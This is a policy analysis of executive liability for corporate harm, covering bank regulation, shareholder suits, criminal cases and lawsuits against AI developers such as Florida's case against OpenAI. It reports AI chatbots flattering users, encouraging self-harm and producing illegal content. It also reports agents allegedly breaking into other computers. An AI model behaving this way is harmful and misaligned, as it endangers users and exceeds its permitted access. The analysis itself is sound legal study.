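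The executives who contested their cases longest paid the least. After a hearing before its own administrative judge, the OCC ordered Russ Anderson to pay $10 million and the two auditors to pay a total of $8.5 million. All three appealed to federal courts. The OCC then settled for less than 1 percent of the $18.5 million total and dropped Russ Anderson's ban. She had always denied the allegations, which included misleading bank examiners.

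American Banker's *OCC settles its last remaining Wells Fargo case for $0* gives several possible reasons for the settlement. The retired judge who heard the cases speculated that the OCC expected to lose on appeal, because courts had become more hostile to penalties that agencies impose in-house. The OCC's leadership had also changed. Russ Anderson's lawyers thought the agency had finally recognised that it had no case. The outcome therefore reveals little about whether the three had failed in their duties.

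The bans probably affected these executives less than they would have affected younger ones. Stumpf and Tolstedt had already left the bank when the OCC banned them, and Russ Anderson, at 67, had retired before she won the right to work at a bank again. A ban could harm an executive with twenty years of work ahead far more than a fine would.

### Who pays the executive's costs

Indemnification, in which a company pays its executives' legal costs, settlements or penalties, seriously weakens the argument that personal liability deters. Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, lets a company cover an executive's fines and settlements in a case brought by an outsider if the executive acted in good faith. Companies also buy insurance for their directors and officers, which can cover some costs that the company itself is not allowed to pay.

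Suppose an executive gains *g* from a violation and has a chance *p* of a personal penalty *L*, and others will pay a share *i* of it. The penalty deters only if

*p(1 − i)L > g*.

If Marlow's chief executive has a one-in-ten chance of a penalty for the early release that earned the $2 million bonus, the penalty must exceed $20 million to outweigh the bonus on average. If the company and its insurer will pay 90 percent of the penalty, it must exceed $200 million.

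Federal rules forbid a bank to reimburse executives for civil penalties or to have its insurance pay those penalties. British regulators have similar rules for financial firms. But insurance can still cover their legal fees. Russ Anderson and the two auditors paid $150,000 in penalties, while Wells Fargo's insurance paid for their defense, which cost many tens of millions of dollars and possibly more than $100 million, American Banker reported.

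Companies have good reasons to pay executives' legal costs. An executive may be innocent, and few people would join a board if a single lawsuit could bankrupt them. Insurance policies usually exclude deliberate fraud, but often only after a final judgment, so an executive who settles can remain covered. This is another reason so few of these cases reach a verdict. Insurance weakens industry bans much less than fines, because nobody else can serve a ban for the executive.

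### Naming the responsible person in advance

After the 2008 financial crisis, British regulators struggled to hold senior bankers responsible for their banks' failures. A parliamentary commission reported in 2013 that bankers had claimed ignorance or pointed to collective decisions. It concluded that when responsibility does not rest with an individual, no one is held responsible.

The result was the Senior Managers Regime, which has applied to banks since 2016 and now covers most of the financial industry. Regulators must approve anyone who takes certain jobs, such as chief executive, head of finance or head of operations. The firm must also divide a list of responsibilities, including whistleblowing and outsourcing, among these managers. Each manager has a written statement of responsibilities, and the firm draws up a map showing how the statements fit together.

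When something goes wrong, the regulator can look up which manager was in charge. That manager is liable only if the regulator shows that they failed to take the steps a person in that job could reasonably be expected to take. If Marlow were a bank, one named manager would be responsible for its records, and could not defend keeping the children's conversations by saying that nobody in particular had decided to keep them.

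The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, published its *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* in 2020. The PRA surveyed 140 firms, and 94 percent of the senior managers who answered thought the regime had improved behaviour in the industry. It acknowledged that firms might be cautious about criticising the regime to their own regulator.

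A survey by the Banking Standards Board, an industry body, is somewhat better evidence. The share of employees who agreed that their senior leaders took responsibility, especially when things went wrong, rose from 58 percent in 2016 to 66 percent in 2019. Neither survey had a comparison group of banks outside the regime, and the mix of employees in the Board's survey changed over time.

The PRA also looked for signs of excessive caution. Some people it interviewed worried that firms would choose safe candidates who resembled their predecessors. Some firms had trouble recruiting from technology companies, where managers knew little about the regime. But demand for technology skills was high everywhere, and the PRA had too little data to tell whether the regime was discouraging candidates.

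### How many cases regulators have brought

Penalties under the Senior Managers Regime are rare. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how British financial firms treat customers and markets, had opened 68 investigations into senior managers since 2017, according to City AM's *FCA under pressure to close cases into senior management*. By 2024 only two people had received final notices.

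Of the 30 investigations that the FCA had closed since January 2022, two led to a fine or public censure and 28 (93 percent) to no formal action, according to figures it released in 2024 to the law firm HSF Kramer (2024). The firm reports that the FCA's chief executive has said the share closed without action should be about a third.

British regulators say the regime has worked better as a deterrent than as a source of fines, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. They may be right, but the number of penalties does not show this, because it would be low whether the regime deterred misconduct by managers or failed to catch it.

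Carlos Abarca, former chief information officer of the British bank TSB, was the first person the PRA fined for breaking the regime's special conduct rules for senior managers. TSB moved its customers to a new computer system in 2018, and many had trouble using their accounts. Abarca had told the board that the main supplier was ready without making sure that TSB had enough evidence (MoneyAge's *Former TSB chief information officer fined by PRA*). He was fined £81,620, while the bank paid about £48.5 million, according to the law firm Linklaters.

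Other cases have concerned managers who kept information from regulators. The FCA decided to fine Carlos Fuenmayor, the chief executive of the bank BancTrust, £99,600 for failing to disclose matters that included an American investigation and sanction (Mondaq). Stephenson Harwood's *FCA Decision Notice in the case of Carlos Ricardo Fuenmayor* identifies a trend towards such cases. The trend makes sense because a regulator can more easily prove that a manager withheld a fact than that the manager supervised a complicated project badly.

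The UK government wants to loosen the regime. Under a 2026 proposal, firms could fill some senior jobs by notifying regulators instead of waiting for approval, according to Simmons & Simmons' *SMCR+ View* (2026). Those managers would still have the same duties.

### Shareholder suits and the duty of oversight

Shareholders can also try to hold directors responsible through a derivative suit, in which they sue on the company's behalf and any money recovered goes to the company. In Delaware, the main legal basis is the duty of oversight, which comes from a 1996 case about Caremark, a healthcare company that had paid about $250 million after employees broke rules on payments to doctors.

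Directors breach their duty of oversight if they make no real attempt to set up a system for reporting serious risks to the board, or if they have one and consciously ignore its warnings. Shareholders who sue must prove that the directors acted in bad faith, so directors who tried to supervise a risk but did it badly are not liable. The judge in *Caremark* described the claim as possibly the hardest in corporate law to win.

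*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) made it somewhat easier for shareholders to sue directors for failing to oversee a company. Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. The shareholders alleged that the board had no food safety committee, did not regularly discuss food safety, and did not require managers to report problems to it. Blue Bell replied that it had followed food regulations and that managers briefed the board on operations. Delaware's Supreme Court let the case continue because food safety was essential to an ice cream company and the board itself had to make an effort to monitor it.

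In 2023 a Delaware judge held that officers, like directors, owe a duty of oversight. Shareholders had accused McDonald's former head of human resources of ignoring signs of widespread sexual harassment. An officer's duty usually covers only their own area, so a head of security would have to report serious security problems but not accounting fraud in another department. The judge later dismissed the case, including the claims against McDonald's directors, who had responded to the warnings they received.

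Boeing's directors faced a claim much like the one against Blue Bell's. Shareholders alleged that before the 737 MAX crashes the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety and received no regular reports about it. A judge allowed the suit to proceed in September 2021, and two months later the parties settled for $237.5 million. Insurers paid the whole amount to Boeing. The company also agreed to add a director with experience in aviation safety.

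Facebook's shareholders sought about $8 billion from Zuckerberg and other current and former leaders over the Cambridge Analytica affair. They argued that the defendants had knowingly let the company break its 2012 FTC order, and that the company had overpaid the FTC to keep Zuckerberg from being named personally. The defendants denied wrongdoing but settled in July 2025, on the second day of trial and before Zuckerberg testified. The settlement, disclosed later, was $190 million.

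Delaware does not let a company reimburse directors for a settlement they owe to the company, since the company would be paying itself. It does let insurers pay, so Meta's leaders probably paid little or nothing themselves, as at Boeing. Shareholders had already covered part of the cost through the premiums the companies paid. The threat of years of litigation and public testimony may still have deterred directors.

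### China's fines on Didi's leaders

Chinese law allows regulators to fine a company's leaders as well as the company. In July 2022 the Cyberspace Administration of China fined the ride-hailing company Didi 8.026 billion yuan (about $1.2 billion) for violations that included illegally collecting passengers' data. It also fined the chief executive, Cheng Wei, and the president, Jean Liu, 1 million yuan (about $148,000) each.

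The $148,000 personal fine for Didi's founders was the most China's personal information law allows for an individual, but the company's own fine was more than 8,000 times as large. For founders of a company worth billions, the personal fine was mainly a public rebuke. The same law also lets regulators temporarily ban responsible people from senior jobs, which could have hurt them much more.

### The case against SolarWinds' security chief

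Personal liability can fall on someone who knew about a problem but lacked the power or budget to fix it. Critics of the SEC's case against Timothy Brown, security chief at the software company SolarWinds, thought he was in this position. Russian hackers had hidden malicious code in SolarWinds' software updates, which gave them access to American government agencies and companies. In October 2023 the SEC sued SolarWinds and Brown for fraud, but did not sue the chief executive.

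The SEC alleged that SolarWinds publicly described its security as much better than Brown and his colleagues did in internal documents. Security officers at other companies objected that such a case would discourage people from writing honest warnings, because those warnings could later become evidence against them. The SEC would reply that Brown was free to criticise the company's security internally, as long as he did not help mislead investors about it.

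In July 2024 a judge dismissed most of the SEC's case against SolarWinds and its chief information security officer, Timothy Brown, leaving mainly the claim about a security statement on the company's website. The SEC dropped the rest in November 2025, so no court decided whether Brown had committed fraud. The dispute is relevant to people who run safety testing at AI companies, who may write less frank reports if regulators penalise the author of a worrying test report but not the executive who released the model anyway.

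### Which rules reach the leaders of an AI company

The FTC can already use its control and knowledge test against an AI company's executives if it first shows that the company broke the law. That is easiest when the company has made a false claim about its product. A consent order could also require a chief executive to certify compliance, as Facebook's does with Zuckerberg. States can bring similar claims under their own laws, and Florida has sued OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally.

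The newer AI laws mostly don't penalize executives. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models provide for fines on the developer. The Senior Managers Regime covers financial firms, and Simmons & Simmons notes that the FCA is paying attention to how their managers meet their duties when the firm uses AI. A bank's managers could therefore be liable for careless use of a chatbot whose developer is outside the regime. The OCC's bans likewise apply only to banking.

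The duty of oversight covers directors and officers of OpenAI and Anthropic, which are Delaware companies. Shareholders could argue that preventing catastrophic misuse or loss of control is as essential to a frontier developer as food safety is to the ice cream maker Blue Bell. A board that never asked for the results of safety tests would be in much the same position as Blue Bell's board.

A board that received the results and released the model after a real discussion would be much safer from such a suit, even if the decision proved disastrous. Directors owe this duty to the company, which may suffer far less harm than everyone else. People hurt by the model could not bring the claim, and while a developer is privately held, those who could are mostly its employees, founders and investors, who may have little wish to sue.

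## Criminal prosecution of executives

A company or its insurer can pay an executive's fine, but the executive must serve a prison sentence personally. Prosecutors can try to convict an executive for taking part in the wrongdoing, for instance by ordering staff to ship contaminated food, or for concealing a problem from the authorities. For a small group of offences, an executive can also be guilty of failing to prevent wrongdoing by employees.

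### Guilt for failing to prevent a violation

A criminal conviction normally requires proof of a guilty mind. The responsible corporate officer doctrine, an American exception, lets courts convict executives of certain public-welfare offences without proof that they intended the violation or knew about it.

The responsible corporate officer doctrine comes from *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943). Buffalo Pharmacal bought drugs from manufacturers and shipped them under its own label, and some were mislabelled or below strength. The jury convicted its president, Joseph Dotterweich, but could not agree about the company. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction by five votes to four. It reasoned that people who buy medicine cannot protect themselves, while the managers who sell it can at least find out what they are shipping.

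*United States v. Park* (1975) extended this to the head of a very large company. John Park ran Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. Inspectors found signs of rats in its Baltimore warehouse and wrote to him. His staff assured him they were dealing with it, but inspectors found more on their next visit. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction and a fine of $250. It held that Congress had imposed a high duty of vigilance on officers with the authority to prevent or correct a violation, as the law firm Kelley Drye explains in *Responsible Corporate Officer Doctrine*. An officer who was powerless to prevent or correct the violation has a defence.

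Critics think this makes conviction too easy. Corporate Compliance Insights objects that prosecutors could apparently prove their case from an executive's job title, and don't have to show that anything the executive did caused the violation.

The doctrine was fairly easy to accept when the penalty was a $250 fine, but prison sentences raised harder questions in the case of Jack DeCoster and his son Peter, who ran Quality Egg in Iowa. In 2010 its eggs gave about 56,000 people salmonella, according to JD Supra. Investigators found that employees had falsified records and lied to auditors. The DeCosters said they had not known that the eggs were contaminated. They pleaded guilty to misdemeanours as responsible corporate officers, according to the appeals court's lead opinion (Murphy, 2016). A judge sentenced each to three months in prison and a $100,000 fine.

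The Eighth Circuit upheld the prison sentences in *United States v. Austin DeCoster* by two votes to one, the law firm Barnes & Thornburg reported, and all three judges wrote separately. The concurring judge agreed with the dissenting judge that imprisoning people purely for what others did would raise serious constitutional concerns, but accepted prison in this case because the trial judge had found the DeCosters themselves negligent. The ruling is therefore weak support for jailing an executive who was careful. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case, according to Faegre Baker Daniels' *A Little Knowledge Goes a Long Way* (2017). Prosecutors rarely seek prison under the responsible corporate officer doctrine, the law firm Cadwalader notes in *The Responsible Corporate Officer Doctrine in the Wake of DeCoster*.

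The responsible corporate officer doctrine covers few offences because legislators must first create a crime that requires no guilty mind, as Congress did for food, drugs and medical devices. The Clean Air Act and the Clean Water Act also name responsible corporate officers, but most environmental crimes require proof of a mental state, according to the law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon. California's and New York's frontier AI laws carry only civil penalties, so the doctrine does not apply to AI developers' leaders under those laws. It could apply to an executive whose company illegally sold an AI product that counts as a medical device.

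### What happened to prosecuted executives

Joseph Sullivan was Uber's chief security officer when hackers took data on about 57 million passengers and drivers in 2016. The FTC was already investigating Uber over an earlier breach, and Sullivan had testified to the agency about ten days before he learned of the new breach. He arranged to pay the hackers $100,000 through a programme meant to reward researchers who report security flaws, and had them sign agreements falsely stating that they had taken no data. A jury convicted him of obstructing the FTC and of misprision of a felony, which means knowing of a serious crime and concealing it.

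The Ninth Circuit upheld both convictions in March 2025. Judge McKeown wrote that the verdict underscored "the importance of transparency even in failure situations", according to The Record's *Appellate court upholds sentence for former Uber cyber executive Joe Sullivan*. In November the court amended its opinion and refused to rehear the case (McKeown (2025), in *United States of America v. Joseph Sullivan*). In March 2026 Sullivan asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the jury should have had to find a closer link between his conduct and the FTC's investigation. Prosecutors never charged Travis Kalanick, who was Uber's chief executive at the time and knew about the payment.

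Stewart Parnell ran the Peanut Corporation of America, whose products caused a salmonella outbreak in 2008 and 2009 that officials linked to nine deaths. The company shipped peanut products with false safety certificates, and Parnell told staff to send out goods before test results came back.

Don Blankenship ran the coal company Massey Energy when an explosion at its Upper Big Branch mine killed 29 people in 2010. Prosecutors argued that he had tolerated constant safety violations to increase production. They also charged him with lying to investors about the company's safety record.

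Prosecutors pursued Volkswagen managers over the software used to cheat on emissions tests. Oliver Schmidt, who had dealt with American regulators for the company, pleaded guilty in the United States. A German court convicted four former managers of fraud in May 2025 and gave two of them suspended sentences. American prosecutors also charged the former chief executive, Martin Winterkorn, but Germany does not extradite its citizens to the United States. His German trial began in September 2024 and stopped within weeks because of his health.

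Mark Forkner, a Boeing pilot, was accused of hiding the expanded role of the 737 MAX's MCAS software from regulators. His lawyers said that Boeing's engineers had withheld information from him and that the government had made him a scapegoat. The jury acquitted him in less than two hours.

| Executive | Main accusation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Stewart Parnell, Peanut Corporation | Fraud and knowingly shipping contaminated food | 28 years in prison |
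| Oliver Schmidt, Volkswagen | Conspiring to deceive regulators and breaking the Clean Air Act | 7 years in prison, $400,000 fine |
| Two Volkswagen managers in Germany | Fraud | 4 years 6 months and 2 years 7 months in prison |
| Don Blankenship, Massey Energy | Conspiring to break mine safety rules; lying to investors | 1 year in prison and a $250,000 fine for the first; acquitted of the second |
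| Jack and Peter DeCoster, Quality Egg | Failing to prevent the sale of contaminated eggs | 3 months in prison and a $100,000 fine each |
| Joseph Sullivan, Uber | Concealing a breach | 3 years' probation, $50,000 fine |
| Mark Forkner, Boeing | Deceiving regulators | Acquitted |

### Why deception brings longer sentences

Most of these executives were prosecuted for deceiving someone, even where the greater harm was physical. Prosecutors can often prove a lie by comparing a statement with an internal email, while a dangerous decision may have been defensible when the executive made it. Lying to the federal government is also a crime in every industry, whereas running a business dangerously is a specific federal crime only where Congress has made it one, as in mining and food.

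Three of the cases do not fit the idea that lies are easier to punish. The jury acquitted Blankenship of lying and convicted him over safety. The DeCosters went to prison without any finding that they had lied. Forkner's prosecution was entirely about deception, and it failed even though Boeing had accepted in its agreement with prosecutors that he had deceived regulators.

The sentences fit this pattern better than the verdicts do. Blankenship received the maximum sentence for his misdemeanour after an explosion that killed 29 people, but the felonies of which the jury acquitted him could have brought up to 30 years. Parnell's sentence was long largely because the jury convicted him of fraud, for which federal sentences rise with the victims' financial losses. Sullivan's probation shows that a cover-up does not always lead to prison, though the judge warned that the next such defendant should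 expect prison. These prominent cases are not a representative sample, so they cannot show how often prosecutors win each kind of case.

### The UK's offences for senior managers

The UK's Online Safety Act also punishes concealment more readily than harmful decisions. Ofcom, which enforces the Act, can require a company to name a senior manager responsible for answering an information request. If the company fails to answer, that manager commits an offence unless they took all reasonable steps to prevent the failure. Giving Ofcom false information or destroying evidence is punishable by up to two years in prison.

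In 2023, dozens of Conservative MPs pushed for prison sentences for managers whose companies failed to protect children, and the government accepted a narrower version. If Ofcom finds a breach and orders specific steps to protect children, a company that ignores the order without a reasonable excuse can be prosecuted. A senior officer who agreed to the offence, or whose neglect led to it, can also be prosecuted and imprisoned for up to two years.

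Making executives criminally liable only if their company disobeys Ofcom avoids the main unfairness of convicting them for failing to prevent harm, because Ofcom has already told the company what it must do. But a manager whose decision injured many children would not commit this offence if the company obeyed Ofcom afterwards.

### Whether prosecuting individuals deters

The evidence that prosecuting executives deters others comes mostly from asking people what they would do. In *Sanction Threats and Appeals to Morality* (1996), Paternoster and Simpson gave business students scenarios involving offences such as price fixing and illegal pollution. The threat of punishment reduced the intention to offend among students who felt little moral objection to the act, but made almost no difference to those who thought it was wrong.

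Deloitte's *The Deterrent Effect of Competition Enforcement by the OFT* (2007), a survey for Britain's competition regulator, found that companies considered criminal penalties for individuals a stronger deterrent than company fines. At the time, Britain had not convicted anyone under its criminal cartel law. Fear of prison may therefore deter cartels for a time without many prosecutions, but the survey measured opinions and could not show whether fewer companies formed cartels.

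Prosecutions also tend to follow disasters, which makes it hard for researchers to isolate their effect. Food companies may have tightened their controls because of Parnell's sentence, but the outbreak, the lawsuits and new food safety rules also gave them reasons to do so.

### Florida's investigation of OpenAI

In April 2026 Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI over a shooting that killed two people at Florida State University a year earlier. According to Michigan Public's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting* (2026), Uthmeier said the accused gunman, Phoenix Ikner, had asked ChatGPT what gun and ammunition to use and when he would find more people on campus.

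Florida treats anyone who aids, abets or counsels a crime as equally guilty of it. Attorney General James Uthmeier said that if ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing murder charges. According to the announcement, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (2026), prosecutors demanded OpenAI's policies on users who threaten harm and on reporting crimes to the police, along with charts of its executives and managers on three dates, including the day of the shooting. The charts could help prosecutors identify who was responsible for those policies.

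The comparison with a person leaves out intent, which is a necessary part of the crime. A shop assistant who tells a customer which ammunition fits a gun is guilty of murder only if the assistant meant to help commit one. Prosecutors would have to prove that someone at OpenAI had that intention, and probably nobody there knew of the conversation while it was happening. Manslaughter through culpable negligence would not require an intention to kill, but prosecutors would have to prove gross carelessness and show that it caused the deaths, even though the gunman made his own decision to shoot.

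Uthmeier later extended the investigation to the murders of two doctoral students at the University of South Florida. In September he said his office was still examining how much executives had known, and he called for new criminal penalties for companies (Perry, 2026, *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes*). Nobody had yet drafted a bill, but CBS News reported that it would cover companies with "practical control" over a model's design, training, deployment or safety settings, and that penalties could include fines, a monitor and a suspension of business in Florida. OpenAI had said in April that it would keep prioritising safety while balancing privacy and other civil liberties. Florida's civil suit against OpenAI and Altman is separate.

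### The French investigation of X and Grok

French prosecutors have gone further, seeking charges against Elon Musk as well as X. They began investigating X in January 2025 over claims that its algorithm was biased and had interfered in French politics. They widened the case after X's chatbot, Grok, produced sexual deepfakes and a post claiming that the gas chambers at Auschwitz were for disinfection. Holocaust denial is a crime in France. Grok later posted that its claim about the gas chambers was wrong, according to Arab News' *French prosecutors seek charges against Elon Musk and X* (2026).

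Paris prosecutors summoned Elon Musk and X's former chief executive, Linda Yaccarino, as the platform's "de facto and de jure managers", JusticeInfo reported. Neither attended the interviews on 20 April 2026. In May the prosecutors handed the case to investigating judges and asked them to place Musk, Yaccarino and three companies under formal investigation. Formal investigation makes someone an official suspect but is not a finding of guilt. If a suspect does not appear, the judges can place them under formal investigation by issuing a warrant, according to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026). Musk has denied the initial accusations and called the investigation politically motivated.

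At the end of August, Johanna Brousse, who leads the Paris prosecutors' cybercrime section, was still calling, in a forthcoming book, for Musk to be placed under formal investigation (Noude, 2026, *Elon Musk : qui est Johanna Brousse*). France may also struggle to obtain evidence from abroad or enforce a sentence there. According to Fortune, Musk welcomed a report that American justice officials had refused to help the investigators.

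Complicity under French law requires someone to have knowingly helped with the crime, so being a manager is not enough to prove the main accusations. The prosecutors' best evidence may concern what X's leaders did after they learned that Grok was producing illegal images, because by then they could no longer say its behaviour had surprised them.

### When nobody intends what a model does

An AI model can do something that would be a crime if a person did it, without anyone having intended the crime. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, examines AI agents that hire people online to carry out parts of a crime. The agent has no guilty mind in law, the developer may not have foreseen the crime, the user may have asked for something legal, and the people hired may not know what they are part of. This adds to the "problem of many hands", in which many employees of a large company may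 each know only a little.

Krook considers five scenarios and four possible culprits in each. Only one of the 20 combinations, a user deliberately telling an AI agent to commit a crime, leads to clear criminal liability. Ten depend on what someone knew or intended, and nine lead to no liability. These figures somewhat exaggerate the gap in liability, because in several of the nine the possible culprit is the AI agent itself, and imprisoning it would serve no purpose.

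Krook suggests that a developer might be criminally negligent if its own tests revealed a danger and it added no safeguards. But courts in common law countries such as Britain and the United States are reluctant to punish people for failing to act.

Developers can often foresee a kind of harm without predicting any particular instance. Suppose Marlow, the fictional chatbot company, tests an agent 1,000 times, and in three tests it tries to break into another company's computers. Marlow's chief executive then releases it without a safeguard, expecting customers to use it a million times. At the same rate, it would attempt about 3,000 break-ins. The chief executive does not want any of them and cannot know who the victims will be, but would find it hard to deny having foreseen them.

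### A new offence of reckless development

Recklessness means knowing about a substantial and unjustifiable risk and taking it anyway. A law against reckless development could therefore apply to Marlow's chief executive without proof of intent. It could also apply before anyone was hurt, as laws against dangerous driving do.

The argument for a new criminal offence for executives is strongest for disasters that would cost more than a developer could pay. Fines deter too little in those cases, but executives would still have reason to fear prison. Existing criminal law could punish them for lying about the danger, but might not punish them for openly accepting it. Krook would go further and make developers strictly liable for some public harms and systemic risks, so that prosecutors would not have to prove a mental state.

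One objection is that experts do not agree on how much risk is unjustifiable. A jury would judge the decision after a disaster, when the danger looks more obvious than it did beforehand. An ambitious prosecutor could also use a vague offence against a company for political reasons. Musk says this has happened to him in France.

The offence might also give developers a reason to run fewer tests or write less frank reports, a worry the SolarWinds case also raised. Courts can treat deliberately avoiding the truth as knowing it, but deliberate avoidance is hard to prove.

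Britain already has a similar offence for bankers. Since 2016, a senior manager whose decision causes a bank to fail can be imprisoned for up to seven years if the manager knew of that risk and the decision fell far below what could reasonably be expected. No banker is known to have been convicted of it. Prosecutors would need to prove what the manager knew and that the decision caused the failure, and they would face the same two problems after an AI disaster.

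A narrower offence would be easier to prove and fairer to executives. Legislators could make it a crime to release a model knowing that the company had skipped a legally required safety test, or to keep running one after a regulator had ordered the company to stop. A jury would not have to decide how much risk was too much. These offences would not cover an executive who ran every required test, received alarming results and released the model anyway, unless the law also set a limit on acceptable results.

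## State lawsuits over harm to chatbot users

American states have mostly used civil suits against AI companies. Many consumer laws do not require the state to prove that anyone intended harm.

The states took the lead partly because the federal government has declined to restrict AI companies. *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026) describes Florida's case against OpenAI as a test of how far states can restrict these companies instead. Many states can also fine a company for a first violation, which the FTC usually cannot.

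State attorneys general had prepared for some time. In February 2025 the National Association of Attorneys General published an analysis of how existing state laws apply to AI products, according to theinnovationattorney's Substack commentary *OpenAI and the Multistate AG Investigation*. In December 2025 attorneys general from both parties wrote to OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and others demanding better chatbot safeguards, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Continues Fight to Protect Children* (2025).

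Some states have also hired private lawyers. Iowa's chief deputy attorney general, Steven Blankinship, recommended hiring a law firm on a contingency fee for the state's OpenAI investigation, meaning the firm would earn money only if the state recovered some. This arrangement lets a small office take on a very large company, but it gives the firm a reason to prefer a big payment to a strict order.

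### The laws that states use

Suppose Marlow, the fictional chatbot company, advertises its homework chatbot as safe for teenagers, although its own tests show that the chatbot sometimes encourages self-harm. Under a **deceptive-practices statute**, the state can build its case by comparing the advertisement with the tests, and it does not need to find a child the chatbot hurt.

Under **product liability**, Marlow can be liable for the chatbot's defective design or a missing warning even if it was careful, but the state must show that the defect caused harm. To prove **negligence**, the state must show that Marlow took less care than it should have and that this caused harm. A **public nuisance** is conduct that unreasonably interferes with a right shared by the public, such as public health. A court can order the company to stop it and repair the damage.

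### The Character.AI cases

The first important rulings came from a private suit. Character.AI lets people talk with chatbots that play fictional characters. Megan Garcia sued its developer in a Florida federal court in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son became attached to one of these chatbots and killed himself. She also sued Google and Character.AI's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas.

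In May 2025 the judge let most of Garcia's claims continue. She was not prepared, at that early stage, to treat the chatbot's output as speech protected by the First Amendment. She allowed the product liability claims only to the extent that they concerned the app's design, such as its lack of age checks, rather than the ideas expressed in it. She also let Garcia gather evidence on whether a Florida court had jurisdiction over the founders.

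In January 2026 the parties told the court that they had agreed to settle on undisclosed terms, so no court decided whether the founders were liable. Character.AI had already stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots, a change the public can observe.

Kentucky sued Character.AI's developer the same month, becoming the first state to take action against an AI chatbot, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026). The state also criticises the service's human-like design in its complaint.

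### Florida's complaint against OpenAI

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026, while a separate criminal investigation continued. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) has ten counts.

| Count | Claim | Main allegation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Unfair and unconscionable practices | OpenAI offered a dangerous product without adequate tests, warnings or age checks |
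| 3 | Deceptive practices | OpenAI falsely presented ChatGPT as safe, reliable and properly tested |
| 4 | Unfair collection of children's data | OpenAI collected data from children under 13 without their parents' consent |
| 5 and 6 | Negligence and gross negligence | OpenAI released ChatGPT carelessly and ignored its own scientists' warnings |
| 7 and 8 | Defective design and failure to warn | ChatGPT was less safe than ordinary users would expect, and nobody told them |
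| 9 | Fraudulent misrepresentation | OpenAI said ChatGPT was safe for teenagers when it knew or should have known otherwise |
| 10 | Public nuisance | ChatGPT harms public health in Florida |

The complaint contrasts OpenAI's advertising with what ChatGPT allegedly did. OpenAI told parents that ChatGPT "helps keep teens safe by default", but Florida alleges that the free version had no age checks. The complaint describes Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself after long conversations in which ChatGPT allegedly helped him plan his death, and Sam Nelson, a Texas teenager who died after ChatGPT allegedly told him that a combination of drugs was safe. It also cites conversations that the man accused of the Florida State University shooting had with ChatGPT.

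Florida argues that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to agree with people because longer conversations bring in more subscriptions and training data. Its main example is Allan Brooks. Over several weeks, ChatGPT allegedly persuaded him that he had broken modern cryptography and told him that he needed the paid version to develop his theory. A former OpenAI safety researcher who read the conversations found that ChatGPT had flattered Brooks in 91 percent of its messages.

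Florida takes many of the facts in its complaint from press reports and from private lawsuits whose allegations no court has tested. Some of the research it cites also proves less than the state suggests. In one MIT study, people who used ChatGPT for longer each day were lonelier, but this may be because lonely people choose to use it more.

The Washington Examiner's *Florida attorney general sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over deceptive practices* quotes OpenAI's reply. The company said it had built a more protective version for minors, a tool that predicts users' ages, and parental controls, and that it uses the protective version whenever it is unsure of someone's age. If that is right, Florida's allegations about age checks are out of date or wrong, though the safeguards may have come too late for some of the people in the complaint.

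### What Florida wants

Florida asks for permanent injunctions, damages, and civil penalties of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation. A company's violation can count as wilful even if it only should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive.

The complaint doesn't specify the number of violations, only that ChatGPT has millions of users in Florida. If a court counted one violation for each of 2 million users, the maximum penalty would be $20 billion. At roughly $580 per violation, the rate a New Mexico judge applied to Meta, the total would be $1.16 billion.

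In September Florida also asked for a temporary injunction, which would apply while the case continues. According to *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026), the state wants the court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails and to bar minors in Florida from using ChatGPT. In the motion, the state also objects to ChatGPT's use of first-person language and the way it prolongs conversations. As evidence, the state cites several incidents in which OpenAI's agents broke into other organisations' computers.

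Florida argued that OpenAI had publicly endorsed such limits, and Attorney General James Uthmeier invited Altman to join the request. According to Walker and Lotz, OpenAI replied that safe development starts with what companies do themselves and that it would work with states on rules for the whole industry.

### The personal claim against Altman

Florida names Altman as a defendant in every count except fraudulent misrepresentation. The state's deceptive-practices law allows claims against officers who directed or knowingly permitted deceptive practices, according to theinnovationattorney. This standard resembles the FTC's test for holding executives liable.

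The complaint alleges that Altman personally directed ChatGPT's design and safety policies and chose which features to release. Its most specific allegation is that OpenAI moved the 2024 launch of GPT-4o to the day before a competing Google release and cut months of safety testing to one week. Altman allegedly overruled safety staff who asked for more time.

If Florida can prove this, it will have shown that Altman not only ran the company but made the decision himself, against the advice of the people responsible for safety. Florida would still have to connect the shorter tests to harm in the state. The complaint lists five people who used GPT-4o, including Raine and Brooks, but not the accused Florida State University gunman.

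Much of the rest of Florida's complaint is weaker. The state devotes many paragraphs to Altman's earlier companies, his brief removal by OpenAI's board in 2023 and former colleagues' claims that he lied to them, often citing a single *New Yorker* article. Courts generally do not accept evidence of bad character as proof that someone acted badly on a particular occasion. Altman also lives in California, so he could argue, as Character.AI's founders did, that a Florida court has no jurisdiction over him.

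### The 42-state investigation

On 12 June, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, subpoenaed OpenAI on behalf of a coalition of 42 states, according to Harvey's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* (2026). New York and California lead the investigation. It covers how OpenAI keeps users engaged, handles their data and protects children, elderly people and other vulnerable users (ConsumerAffairs, *States are probing OpenAI’s impact on children and vulnerable users*).

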